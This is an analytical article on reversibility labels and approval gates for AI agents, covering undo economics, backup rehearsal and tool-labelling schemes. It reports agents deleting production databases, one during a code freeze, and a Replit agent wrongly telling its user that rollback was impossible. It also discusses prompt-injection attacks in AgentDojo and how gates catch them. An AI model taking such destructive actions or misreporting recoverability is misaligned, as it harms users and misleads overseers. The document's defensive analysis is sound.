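Waiting is worth $55 more on average, even though the fare rises, because the company avoids paying for a trip it may not need. A fully refundable ticket today would be even better if it cost less than $350. The company should therefore be willing to pay up to $50 extra for reversibility.

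This argument can also favour acting now. If there is a 40% chance that the flight will sell out overnight, the value of waiting falls to 0.7 × 0.6 × $250 = $105, and the company should buy today. A gate that holds the booking until morning for approval may lose the seat for good. Sunstein (2006) made a similar objection about environmental law in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, arguing that precautions can cause irreversible losses too, because society can't recover the money it spends on them. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and Reversibility in Societal Decision-Making*, separates revoking a decision from reversing its effects. The company can revoke its decision to wait at any time, but that won't bring back a seat someone else has bought.

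Suppose that in the failing deployment, a full disk stops the website from recording orders, and the agent asks at 3 a.m. to delete old log files. The engineer wakes up and approves at 3:40. The gate has prevented an unapproved deletion, but the shop has lost 40 minutes of orders, and some of those customers won't come back. People soon notice a mistaken refusal like this one, but noticing it doesn't recover the sales.

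The objection can apply too broadly, since every delay uses up time that nobody can get back. Deciding whether acting or waiting is worse requires comparing the likely losses, and a reversibility rule was supposed to make such estimates unnecessary. A rule writer can limit the problem by listing cases in which delay is known to be harmful, such as a website that is down or a reservation about to lapse, and choosing a smaller action for each that keeps the options open. For example, the agent could reserve a seat without paying for it. For a large payment, *Authorizing AI Agents on Payment Rails That Don't Forgive* recommends first sending a trivial sum and waiting until the recipient confirms it. With the full disk, the agent could move the oldest logs to another disk without asking, and wait until the engineer is awake to decide whether to delete them.

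## Testing whether an undo works in practice

Moving the logs to another disk keeps the decision open only if someone can move them back. Limits on an undo's cost, delay and residue also apply only if the undo works. A documented undo may fail when people need it, and data that everyone has given up as lost may turn out to be recoverable.

### Data that came back unexpectedly

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company whose platform writes and hosts software. During a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything, the agent deleted the app's production database, which held its live data. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. A news report in the AI Incident Database quotes Lemkin as saying afterward, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback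 did work."

Replit had documented that a rollback includes "any database changes", according to documentation quoted in The Stack. Accounts differ on who restored the data. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered it manually, while an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. Lemkin's posts about the deletion and the successful rollback are at most about a day apart. Someone who had believed the agent might never have tried a rollback.

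PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies, waited longer. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 was working in PocketOS's test environment when it found that a login didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting provider Railway. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the volume held the production database and that the deletion took nine seconds. The deletion also erased the backups, because Railway kept them on the same volume.

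A customer could easily have expected to recover the data. Railway's documentation page *Backups* offered recovery of all content stored in volumes, with daily backups kept for six days and weekly backups for 27 days. The documentation also warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, but Crane complained that this warning was buried.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover anything. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer customers no longer had accounts in the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

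Railway later recovered the data. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that PocketOS was "back up with all their data". *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) dates the recovery to two days after the deletion. According to PC Gamer, Railway recovered a more recent backup. If so, the last changes before the deletion may still be missing.

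Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for events such as hardware failure, even for customers who have not set up their own backups. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Before the recovery, the deletion therefore looked irreversible to PocketOS, which could not restore the data itself, although Railway could.

The outcome also depended on how the agent deleted the volume. Until that week, customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to cancel, but a deletion through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect immediately. Abdelwahab notes that agents tend to use the API, so they had the less reversible version of the same action. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both.

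Giving up on recovery too early can make a recoverable loss permanent, because people start working with whatever they have left. In March 2019, staff at the University of Cambridge meant to restore an old backup of their code-hosting system to a test machine but restored it over the live system. According to the university's *GitLab Data Loss Incident Report* (2019), staff were confused about the timeline and didn't realize for about an hour that a later backup existed. By then the live database contained new changes, which simply restoring the later backup would have erased.

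### Backups that failed when people needed them

Before 31 January 2017, GitLab, which runs a website where developers store code, had good reason to think it could recover from an accidental deletion. It had several ways of restoring its database. That night, an engineer meant to empty the database directory on a standby server and emptied the one on the main server. The engineer stopped the command a second or two after noticing the mistake, but about 300 gigabytes had already gone. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes what staff found when they looked for a copy:

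| Recovery method | What staff found |
|---|---|
| Daily export to Amazon's cloud storage | No files. The export program was too old for the database and stopped with an error, and the mail system rejected the warnings |
| Daily disk snapshots in Microsoft's cloud | Nobody had switched them on for the database servers |
| Standby copy of the database | An engineer had just wiped it while trying to repair it |
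| Daily snapshot for the test environment | A usable copy, but almost 24 hours old |

Luckily for GitLab, an engineer had taken an extra snapshot for an unrelated test about six hours before the accident. Copying it back from the test environment's slow disks took about 18 hours. GitLab lost roughly six hours of changes, which it estimated at 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 user accounts. The Register's *GitLab.com successfully restores data from a staging server* (2017) quotes the incident log, in which staff counted five backup or replication techniques and found none "working reliably or set up in the first place".

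If four backups each fail independently one time in ten, all four fail together one time in 10,000. GitLab's failures were related. Nobody was responsible for testing the backups, so faults could go unnoticed in any of them. GitLab had left disk snapshots off because it assumed the other methods were sufficient. The repair that led to the accident had also left GitLab without its standby copy. PocketOS's data and backups were even more closely connected, since one call deleted both. A backup that reliably survives a broken disk may be useless when an agent deletes the volume, so reliability has to be estimated for the particular mistake.

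In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality series *The Challenge Sverige* about a month before its premiere, because someone had deleted the finished edit. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) cited unnamed sources who blamed an AI agent and said that hundreds of days of work were lost and could not be recreated. Both claims appear to have been wrong. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4's investigation found human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved. The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the season again, and the premiere moved to 2027. A working backup would have restored the edit exactly, while recutting is compensation and takes far longer.

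A developer who lost a website's database in July 2026 recovered only part of it from backups. Antipov (2026) retells the developer's Reddit post in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. The developer had given an agent running Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database, hosted on Supabase. The agent used a database tool called Prisma to run a command that compares versions of a database's design. The command empties and rebuilds a "shadow" database, but the agent gave it the live database's address, so Prisma emptied the live database.

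Prisma reset all 22 tables. Two disappeared completely, because the outdated design files that Prisma worked from didn't mention them. The developer could recover most of the data from backups and other sources, but still had to rebuild parts of the site and refill the database. Antipov doesn't report how long this took. The harm was small because the site was a personal project, but the command is worrying for anyone who labels tools by name, because a comparison sounds like it has no effect and few people would prepare an undo for it.

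### Closing a browser tab

These incidents became news because something went badly wrong, so they can't show how often an undo fails. Waghmare and Sufi instead ran a controlled test of a minor loss, in which an agent closes a browser tab that contains an unsent draft.

The testers entered two drafts into five versions of a web form, closed the tab and tried to get the text back in Chromium, Firefox and Safari. Four versions had a plain text box. One of these saved nothing, and another used session storage, which belongs to a single tab. The other two used local storage, which the browser keeps after the tab closes, but one saved every change and the other saved only the first edit. The fifth version was a rich text editor, which allows formatting, and it saved nothing. Every test gave the same result when repeated.

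| What the form saved | Open the address again, all three browsers | Reopen the closed tab, Chromium and Firefox | Reopen the closed tab, Safari | Restart with the same profile, Chromium and Firefox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Lost | Full draft | Lost | Lost |
| Session storage | Lost | Full draft | Lost | Lost |
| Every change, in local storage | Full draft | Full draft | Full draft | Full draft |
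| First edit only, in local storage | First edit | Full draft | First edit | First edit |
| Nothing, in a rich text editor | Lost | Lost | Lost | Not tested |

Saving every change worked by every route in the table. It failed in one further test, when Waghmare and Sufi restarted Chromium and Firefox with a separate profile that had none of the earlier profile's stored data. This failure matters for any agent that starts each task with a clean profile.

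An engineer who tested the undo by reopening a Firefox tab with an ordinary text box would conclude that closing tabs is safe, but a rich text editor in the same browser can lose text. Checking only that the reopened form isn't empty could also miss a partial loss, because the form may bring back only the first edit.

"Lost" in the table means the route returned no text, not that a specialist could never find it. The results also don't establish that Safari itself is worse, because Waghmare and Sufi ran it on an ordinary desktop, but ran the other two browsers without a visible window and reopened tabs through different software. They didn't test crashes or drafts saved on a server.

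### What an unreliable undo costs

The label "restorable" treats an undo that always works and one that usually works as the same. To see how much the difference matters, let *p* be the chance that an action is a mistake, *q* the chance that the undo then works, *c* the cost of a successful undo and *L* the full loss if it fails. The expected loss, meaning the average over many such actions, is

*p*[*qc* + (1 − *q*)*L*]

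Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its actions, a successful undo costs $40, and an unrecovered mistake costs $10,000. If the undo works 95% of the time, the expected loss per action is

0.01 × [0.95 × $40 + 0.05 × $10,000] = 0.01 × [$38 + $500] = $5.38

With a certain undo, it would be $0.40.

| Chance that the undo works | Expected loss per action |
|---|---|
| 0% | $100.00 |
| 50% | $50.20 |
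| 95% | $5.38 |
| 99% | $1.40 |
| 99.9% | $0.50 |
| 100% | $0.40 |

The 95% undo removes almost $95 of the $100, so it is well worth having. But it still leaves more than 13 times the loss left by an undo that always works, and failed undos account for $5 of the remaining $5.38. Raising the success rate by one percentage point saves about $1 per action, while halving the cost of the undo saves only 19 cents. An organisation with a cheap but untested undo should therefore put its effort into testing.

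The formula can also show when approval is worthwhile. If a person's review costs $2 and catches every mistake, letting the agent act alone is cheaper only if the undo works more than about 98.4% of the time. Real reviewers miss some mistakes, which lowers that figure. A label can't show whether approval is worthwhile unless whoever assigns it has some idea of *q*.

Two outcomes are often too few. GitLab got back everything except six hours of changes, which was neither a success nor a full loss. A rule writer can average over more outcomes, as with the mistaken flight booking. If 90% of undos cost $40, 8% leave a $2,000 loss and 2% fail completely, the expected loss is

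0.01 × [0.90 × $40 + 0.08 × $2,000 + 0.02 × $10,000] = $3.96

An undo also fails if nobody notices the mistake before the recovery window closes, so *q* has to include the chance of noticing in time.

The formula still needs estimates of risk and harm, and an organisation may have little idea how often its agent will delete the wrong volume. But the organisation can gather evidence about *q* by trying the undo, without waiting for an accident.

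### How to rehearse an undo

Waghmare and Sufi argue that a claim of recovery should be falsifiable, meaning that a test could prove it wrong. They want each tool's record to name the affected state, the principal's authority, the saved information, the recovery action and the conditions under which that action works. The claim "the on-call engineer can restore yesterday's bookings within an hour" comes close to meeting this standard, unlike "we have backups."

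GitLab now tests such claims regularly. Every day it restores its application databases to a new machine and runs queries on them. Every hour it restores a randomly selected disk of Git repositories and checks for recent commits. Every quarter, staff simulate a disaster and measure how long recovery takes and how much data they lose. GitLab exempts files in object storage, a kind of cloud storage, because it considers them already protected by old versions and delayed deletion. This may be right, but in 2017 GitLab also left out a safeguard because it trusted the others.

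A smaller organisation could rehearse the undo of an agent's action like this:

1. Write down the state boundary, the limits on time and residue, and who will carry out the undo.
2. Build a test copy of the system with realistic data, using credentials that can't change the live one. The Cambridge accident shows why.
3. Record the state, then have the agent perform the action through the interface it uses in real work. A test through Railway's website would have missed the problem with its API.
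4. Make a few changes that a colleague might make, to see whether the undo overwrites them.
5. Wait as long as people would normally take to notice the mistake.
6. Ask the person named in step 1 to restore the data with their usual permissions and the written instructions, without help from whoever wrote them. Time the whole process, including the search for the right backup.
7. Compare the result with the recorded state and the colleague's changes. Then run the program that depends on the data, since a database can look complete and still not work.
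8. Make a backup fail on purpose and check that somebody receives the warning. GitLab's warnings went out in 2017, but nobody received them.

Some actions don't allow a full rehearsal. An airline won't let a company book and cancel a hundred flights for practice, though the company could make one refundable booking and cancel it. A customer who relies on a provider's disaster backups may have to ask who can restore them, how long it takes and when the provider last tried. After the PocketOS deletion, Crane called for providers to publish commitments on recovery.

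### What a passed rehearsal leaves open

A rehearsal tests the system as it was on that day. GitLab's export would have passed when the export program and the database were the same version, and failed after an upgrade to only one of them. An undo can also stop working because permissions change or backups expire. Restoring a small sample in two minutes doesn't show that the full database can be restored within a day.

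Rehearsals are also simpler than accidents, because everyone knows that something is missing and which action caused it, and nothing else is broken. In the GitLab outage, by contrast, the main database and its standby were both empty, and the staff were already tired from hours of work on an overloaded system.

Even under constant conditions, a few successes are weak evidence of high reliability. An undo that fails at a rate *f* has a (1 − *f*)ⁿ chance of passing *n* independent rehearsals in a row. After 20 passes, a failure rate of almost 14% is still plausible, because an undo that unreliable would pass all 20 about one time in twenty. By the same standard, showing that an undo works at least 98.4% of the time, as the example with the $2 review requires, takes about 185 passes in a row. That would take about six months of daily tests or eight days of hourly tests.

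Rehearsing an undo repeatedly on easy cases doesn't show whether it will work on hard ones. A soft reset in Git could pass 185 rehearsals on ordinary commits and still lose the merge markers the first time an agent commits a merge. It is better to vary the rehearsals, choosing the variations based on what could destroy the data and its backup together.

A reversibility label that relies on a successful rehearsal should expire, because the result goes out of date. The label could expire a month after the last successful rehearsal, or sooner if someone changes the database version, the backup settings or the agent's permissions. The gate would then treat the action as irreversible.

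## Labelling tool calls and checking whether the labels agree

An organisation can label a tool call's reversibility based on the tool's name, the name and arguments together, or the state of the system when the agent makes the call. It can also use a language model to label the call in context.

A label based only on the tool name "delete_file" is the same for every deletion. A rule that also uses the arguments can distinguish a folder of temporary files from a folder of customer orders. A gate that uses the current state can check whether a snapshot of the folder exists. A model that processes the context might also detect that another program generated the file and could generate it again. Each method uses more information than the one before, but its labels are harder for a person to check in advance.

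Names are a poor guide to what tools do. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote a program to find "destructive" tools, meaning those that can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. The program looked for verbs such as "delete" and "send" in tool names, and also used descriptions, declared hints and confirmation code. Language models then listed every tool in 40 code repositories, and 319 of those tools were destructive. The program had detected 188 of the 319 but labelled only 54 as destructive.

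Rules about arguments can also produce wrong labels. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, each tool starts with a label for its broadest effect, and rules lower the label for particular arguments, such as a file edit in preview mode. They advise that such a rule should describe a safe form exactly, because a call without dangerous words may still be unsafe. For example, a database query that begins with SELECT, the command for reading data, can call a function that changes something. Their software gave the expected label in all 738 tests, but they derived the expected labels from the same rules, so the tests show only that the software follows those rules.

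Kang and colleagues' gate uses a record of the current state, which it rebuilds at every turn from the database and the agent's earlier calls. A person can declare that an undo works only under a certain condition, and the gate counts that undo only while the condition holds. A rule writer could use this to make the label of a booking with 24-hour free cancellation change when the 24 hours end.

### Five classes and a registry of 536 tools

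Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes. They also published a registry that labels 536 tools from 20 servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents.

| Class | What puts a call in it | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | It changes nothing within the stated boundary | 333 | 62.1% |
| Restorable | The principal has a record of the earlier state and can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | 31 | 5.8% |
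| Compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited, predictable cost | 18 | 3.4% |
| Hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort, or the call affects access, passwords, availability or physical objects | 39 | 7.3% |
| Irreversible | It discloses information, or has another effect that nobody can recall or compensate for | 115 | 21.5% |

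The labels assume that a call does what the agent asked, so they don't cover malfunctioning tools. A call with several effects gets the label of its least reversible effect, and a tool missing from the registry counts as irreversible. The SQLite tool for changing data is labelled "irreversible", although in the experiments a saved value was enough to restore a changed row. This is consistent with labelling by the broadest effect, since the tool can also make changes that nobody has prepared to undo.

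"Hard to recover" is the least satisfactory class because it includes some calls that are difficult to undo and others chosen for what they change. Removing a colleague's access is "hard to recover" even if the principal administers the accounts and restoring the access may take seconds. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the class mixes these criteria. A cautious organisation may well want approval for every change to access, but that is a judgment about severity, which a separate rule could express.

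### One reviewer's second opinion

Waghmare and Sufi wrote the registry with help from AI, and all its entries are still drafts. To check the entries, they sampled 150 tools, including every tool in the restorable and compensable classes. Sufi rated 148 of them and left two Stripe payment tools unrated for lack of evidence about how they worked.

Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher (less reversible) and six were lower.

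| Registry label | Tools rated | Same | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| Restorable | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| Compensable | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| Hard to recover | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| Irreversible | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |

The registry labels 31 tools restorable, but Sufi agreed on only one of them. Sufi rated 15 of the others compensable, ten hard to recover and five irreversible. The only other tool Sufi rated restorable is one the registry calls irreversible. The restorable class matters most for deciding what an agent may change on its own, so an organisation using the registry's labels would write very different rules from one using Sufi's.

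Agreement was high at the ends of the scale and low in the middle. The ratings matched for 58 of the 68 tools that the registry labels "no effect" or "irreversible", but for only 17 of the 80 in between. Overall, 51% of labels matched, in a sample that deliberately overrepresents the middle. If the sample had the same mix of classes as the whole registry, about 74% would match, mainly because most tools only read data. The higher figure therefore offers little support for a rule about tools that change things.

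Waghmare and Sufi trace the differences to assumptions about whether outsiders might see a change, who can carry out the recovery, and whether to allow for failures. A few differences were mistakes. For example, one AI suggestion labelled a browser search tool "no effect" and missed an option that saves the results to a file.

### What would measure agreement between people

The review can't measure how often people agree, because only one person, Sufi, took part. Sufi is an author of the scheme and saw the AI's suggestions. For the first nine ratings, Sufi gave explanations and followed an AI recommendation once. For the other 139, Sufi approved AI-proposed ratings in batches. So the review mostly compares a registry drafted with AI to ratings proposed by AI. Waghmare and Sufi had planned an experiment with three people, and they say this review doesn't replace it.

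Even with several raters, the percentage of matching labels can mislead when one label is rare. Suppose two people each call 10% of tools irreversible, choosing them at random. They will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of tools without having read anything about them. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*_o − *p*_e) / (1 − *p*_e)

Here *p*_o is the observed share of matching labels and *p*_e is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for the random pair and 1 for perfect agreement.

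Two studies of other kinds of label show how much correcting for chance agreement matters. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged whether comments in human peer reviews were correct. They agreed on 84.7% of comments, but kappa was only 0.12 because they would have agreed on about 83% by chance. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three annotators independently judged the same 100 agent runs. They agreed 89.3% of the time on average, and kappa was 0.78. They passed 44% of the runs and failed the rest, so they would have agreed only about 51% of the time by chance.

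Yao and colleagues come closest to testing a reversibility label. Labellers using their coding guide judge whether a call has an outside effect that is "hard to undo". Two language models from different companies labelled 366 tools separately and agreed on 89% of them, with a kappa of 0.70. Two people then labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' labels. They were sure about 56, and their label matched the models' on 51. In the other five cases, the models had labelled an action destructive, such as renaming a project, but the people thought it was reversible or harmless. The two people settled each label by discussion, so how often they agreed beforehand is unknown.

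These results suggest that a yes-or-no question with a list of typical effects can produce fairly consistent answers. But Yao and colleagues didn't ask anyone to distinguish between restorable, compensable and hard-to-recover actions, which is where Sufi's ratings differed most from the registry.

To test the five classes properly, several people would need to rate the same calls independently, without seeing the registry or an AI's suggestions. They would all need the same evidence about each tool, the same principal and the same state boundary. A second group could usefully be given only the tools' names and descriptions. If the first group agreed far more often, the disagreement would come mainly from details missing from the question, which a rule writer can add. If the first group still disagreed over "compensable" and "hard to recover", those classes would be vague and would need limits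 in money or hours.

### Hints that tool makers declare

Tool makers can also supply labels. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a server attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool.

| Hint | What "yes" means | If the hint is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing in its environment | No |
| Destructive | Its changes may destroy something, not only add to it | Yes |
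| Idempotent | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | No |
| Open-world | The tool deals with outside entities, such as websites | Yes |

None of the hints indicates whether an action can be undone. A tool that publishes a post only adds something, so its maker can honestly mark it as non-destructive, even though it discloses information. A tool that deletes files is destructive even if the system keeps ten old versions of each.

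Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their registry's classes so that they could compare the two. They counted read-only tools as having no effect and any other open-world tools as irreversible. Of the remaining tools, they counted non-destructive ones as restorable and destructive ones as hard to recover. They found usable hints for 481 of the 536 tools. For 118 of these, the translated label differed from the registry's; it was higher for 85 and lower for 33. The labels differed for all 13 compensable tools in the comparison, because no combination of hints translates to "compensable".

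Of the 363 matches, 280 were easy cases where the hints and the registry both indicated no effect. Among the 178 tools that have an effect according to the registry, the hints matched for only 83. Since the registry is itself a draft, a mismatch doesn't show which label is wrong. The most worrying mismatches are ten tools labelled irreversible in the registry but marked read-only by their makers. A gate that relied on the hints would let an agent use these tools freely.

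Hints are also only as trustworthy as whoever wrote them. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* says that hints are not guaranteed to describe a tool faithfully, and that software should never decide whether to use a tool based on hints from an untrusted server. The project's blog reports that Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of the protocol, asked during its design how software could use a flag it couldn't trust. It adds that hints may still be useful when a company runs both the server and the agent (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

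Many tools have no hints, or no useful ones. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) collected the hints for 98,291 tools on servers listed in MCP's official directory. They found at least one hint on 74% of the tools, but a single publisher had supplied 45% of all the tools and given each of them all four hints. Of the other publishers' tools, 47% had no hints. The destructive hint is also meaningful only on tools that aren't read-only, and such tools with the hint made up only 12.9% of the total.

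### Letting a model read the context

The text of some calls reveals almost nothing about their effects. The command "python script.py" runs whatever program script.py contains, which might print the date or empty a database. Gomes and McPeak use this example in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* to explain why Cursor, a coding agent company, has a small language model review some calls before they run. The model can open the script and search the rest of the project before it decides.

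Reading the script is better than guessing from the command, but it may not be enough. The script may download another program and run it, or delete rows from a database on another machine. Whether anyone can restore those rows depends on backups that the project's files may not mention.

Also, Cursor's model classifies a call by whether the user's request justifies it, not by whether the call is reversible. It is more cautious when a mistake would be more serious. A user's request to delete a database that has no backup justifies the deletion, but the deletion is still irreversible.

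Anthropic combines the two questions in an example of what its classifier should block. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent deleted branches from the shared server. Anthropic would block this because the request was vague, the user may have meant only branches on their own computer, and the deletion was destructive and irreversible. Whether it was irreversible is debatable, because anyone who still has a copy of a branch can upload it again, and GitHub often keeps removed commits for years. But the user would have to know which branches were missing and who had copies. A small team that notices the same day may therefore be able to restore the branches, while the deletion may be practically irreversible for a large project that notices months later.

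A model may also give different labels to the same call. Gomes and McPeak checked for this by running test cases repeatedly. If the model allowed a case six times and blocked it four times, the policy or the prompt was usually underspecified. Repeating cases is an easy way to find gaps in a definition before asking several people to apply it. However, consistent labels aren't necessarily correct, since a model can make the same mistake every time. They also tested the model on 6,122 labelled examples from Cursor's developers, along with invented dangerous cases. Whenever they changed the policy's categories, they had to relabel or rebuild this test set.

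### What a one-word answer hides

The simplest way to label a tool call with a model is to describe the call and have the model answer "reversible" or "irreversible". Suppose the call books a hotel room that the principal can cancel for a $40 fee. The booking is reversible if compensating for it by cancelling is enough, but irreversible if the original state must be restored, because the principal is still out $40. The model has to use one of these definitions, and its one-word answer won't show which.

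The total depends heavily on which classes count as irreversible. The class named "irreversible" contains 115 of the tools in Waghmare and Sufi's registry, or 21.5%. Including the hard-to-recover tools raises the number to 154, and including the compensable ones raises it to 172, or 32.1%.

Using only two labels can also hide disagreements. If "reversible" covers everything up to and including "compensable", Sufi's ratings match the registry for 114 of the 148 tools, or 77%, instead of 51%. The 39 hidden disagreements include the 15 tools that the registry calls restorable and Sufi calls compensable, a difference that matters to a principal who doesn't want to pay cancellation fees.

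A better prompt asks for the details that Waghmare and Sufi want in each tool's record, such as where the earlier state is saved and who can restore it. The model should also be able to answer "unknown", which the gate would treat as irreversible. Software can then check some of the answers. If the model names a snapshot, for example, the gate can confirm that it exists before letting the call run.

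### Counting calls and counting tools

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses model-based labels on a much larger scale. Claude classified a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through Anthropic's public API, and 0.8% of them appeared to be irreversible. The post gives one example, sending an email to a customer. The precise definitions are in a separate appendix, so a reader of the post alone can't tell whether a booking with a cancellation fee counts as irreversible.

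When a label is this rare, small errors have a large effect. If Claude wrongly labelled one harmless call in 125 as irreversible, it would report 0.8% even if no call was irreversible. If it missed half of the irreversible calls and mislabelled one harmless call in 1,000, a reported share of 0.8% would mean a true share of about 1.4%. Anthropic checked its classifications against internal data where it could, but privacy rules prevented staff from reading the customers' calls. Anthropic also couldn't always distinguish real actions from simulated ones.

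The registry's 21.5% is a share of tools, while Anthropic's 0.8% is a share of calls, so the lower figure doesn't show that the registry's is too high. Suppose an agent has five tools, and only the one that sends email is irreversible. If eight of its 1,000 calls send email, 20% of its tools are irreversible but only 0.8% of its calls. Anthropic's sample contains many harmless calls, since nearly half come from software engineering, where an agent may read and edit files hundreds of times in one task.

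The two figures also differ in what they measure about each item. The registry labels a tool by its broadest effect, even if agents rarely use it that way, while Claude judged particular calls in context. The definitions and the selection of tools may differ as well. Anthropic's figure is a better guide to how often agents do something irreversible, and the registry's to how many tools need a rule.

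### Two deletions that are recoverable only separately

Anthropic examined each call in isolation, as most labelling schemes do. But two calls that are each reversible can together cause a permanent loss. Suppose the agent repairing the failing deployment finds that the disk is full and holds both the shop's database and a complete, up-to-date backup of it.

| What the agent deletes | What remains | How to recover |
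|---|---|---|
| The backup | The database | Copy the database again |
| The database | The backup | Restore the database from the backup |
| Both | Neither | No way to recover |

If someone labels deleting a database and deleting its backup before the task starts, "restorable" is correct for each. But once the agent has deleted one, deleting the other becomes irreversible. A fixed label therefore can't be right for a deletion both when it comes first and when it comes second.

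To avoid the mistake, a gate should judge each call in the state in which it will run. In the planning notation from earlier, let *s* be the starting state, *a* the deletion of the backup and *b* the deletion of the database. Both actions are reversible in *s*, but *b* will run in the state γ(*s*, *a*), where it is irreversible because there is no backup.

If every call in a sequence passes that test, the principal can undo the whole sequence by working backwards. Undoing *b* returns the system to γ(*s*, *a*), and undoing *a* then returns it to *s*. This argument assumes that the state includes any saved copies the undos need and that nobody else changes anything in the meantime. It also covers only restoration. With compensation, each undo may leave a small loss or difference, and these can add up to more than the principal will accept.

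Kang and colleagues score a sequence by its weakest step, so one irreversible call gives the whole sequence a score of zero. This works only if the score of each step takes the earlier steps into account. Suppose a rule says that deleting either of two copies is reversible while the other exists, and the agent submits both deletions together. A gate that checks both deletions before running either could give the pair a high score, because both copies still exist at that point. Kang and colleagues' gate may have this weakness, since it doesn't simulate the results of each call.

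Two agents working at the same time can cause the same loss. One checks that the backup exists and deletes the database, while the other checks that the database exists and deletes the backup. Trofimov and Novikov describe a similar failure with a travel budget of €1,500. An agent books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel, each within the budget, then finds that the total exceeds it. It can cancel the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable.

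An organisation can prevent many of these failures by recording what each label depends on. The entries for deleting the database and deleting its backup would each name the other copy. When an agent asks to delete one copy, the gate would first remove the "restorable" label from deleting the other, and put it back only after someone has made and checked a new copy. The gate would also have to handle deletions one at a time, so that two agents can't both pass the check before either deletion has run.

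## What happens when permission depends on the label

A gate with accurate labels may still interrupt people too often or block calls unnecessarily. In late 2026, researchers published the first measurements of gates that use reversibility and of agents with information that an action can be undone.

### Replaying recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi tested their gate on 2,158 runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that other projects had recorded, not on live agents. About half came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. The rest came from tau2-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers under a company's policy. Software went through the recorded calls and counted a pause for each one labelled compensable, hard to recover or irreversible, because the gate asks a person about those calls.

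For comparison, they applied one rule that requires permission before any call that writes something, and another that requires it only before high-severity calls. Attacks succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the call responsible in 29 of them.

| Rule | Attack calls paused, of 29 | Pauses in 1,209 harmless runs | Successful harmless runs with no pause, of 770 |
|---|---|---|---|
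| Ask before high-severity calls | 9 | 1,087 | 312 |
| Ask before any write | 18 | 1,895 | 118 |
| Reversibility gate | 29 | 1,904 | 119 |
| Same gate, with web reads treated as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 | 119 |

The gate catches 11 more attacks than the write rule, with nine more pauses, only because it counts fetching a web page as a possible disclosure once the agent has read data. The last row shows that without this assumption, the gate catches no more attacks than the write rule. An organisation could probably get the same benefit by adding web fetches to the write rule, without labelling anything as restorable or compensable.

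The nine extra pauses are also a net figure. All 11 extra attacks came from a simulated Slack workspace, where pauses in harmless runs rose from 34 to 47. In an office domain with email and a calendar, the gate paused four fewer times than the write rule. In the other five domains, it paused as often as the write rule in every run. Hardly any change in these runs counted as restorable, so the gate rarely let the agent change anything without a pause.

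Saving copies in advance removed only one pause. The runs contained 59 calls that added text to a file, and 15 of them met the conditions for restoring the file from a private copy, but only one of those 15 was in a harmless run. Giving the agent a budget for compensable actions might remove many more pauses, but the replay didn't include one. So the number of pauses depends on whether "reversible" includes "compensable".

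The perfect score leaves out 18 successful attacks that the researchers couldn't trace to a call, so the gate's true coverage could be anywhere from 62% to 100%.

A pause prevents harm only if the person then refuses. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny agents' requests, half of which were unsafe. With a conventional prompt that briefly described the action, volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests. One unsafe request was to send a file to an approved auditor, which looked harmless unless the reviewer knew the agent had built the file from data the user wanted to keep private.

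People approved 24% of the unsafe requests even with the best interface, which displayed the user's original restriction, the exact action and a statement of its combined effect. If reviewers with the conventional prompt approved the 29 attack calls at the same rate as they approved unsafe requests, about 16 would go ahead. Reviewers might do worse in real use, because unsafe requests would be much rarer and less expected.

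### How POLAR scores an undo

POLAR, the gate that Kang and colleagues built, doesn't ask anyone. In their main experiment, it refused any change for which it couldn't find a good enough undo. A human curator first describes each tool with one or more of five relations:

| Relation | Meaning | Airline example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | Another tool exactly reverses the change | None | *w* |
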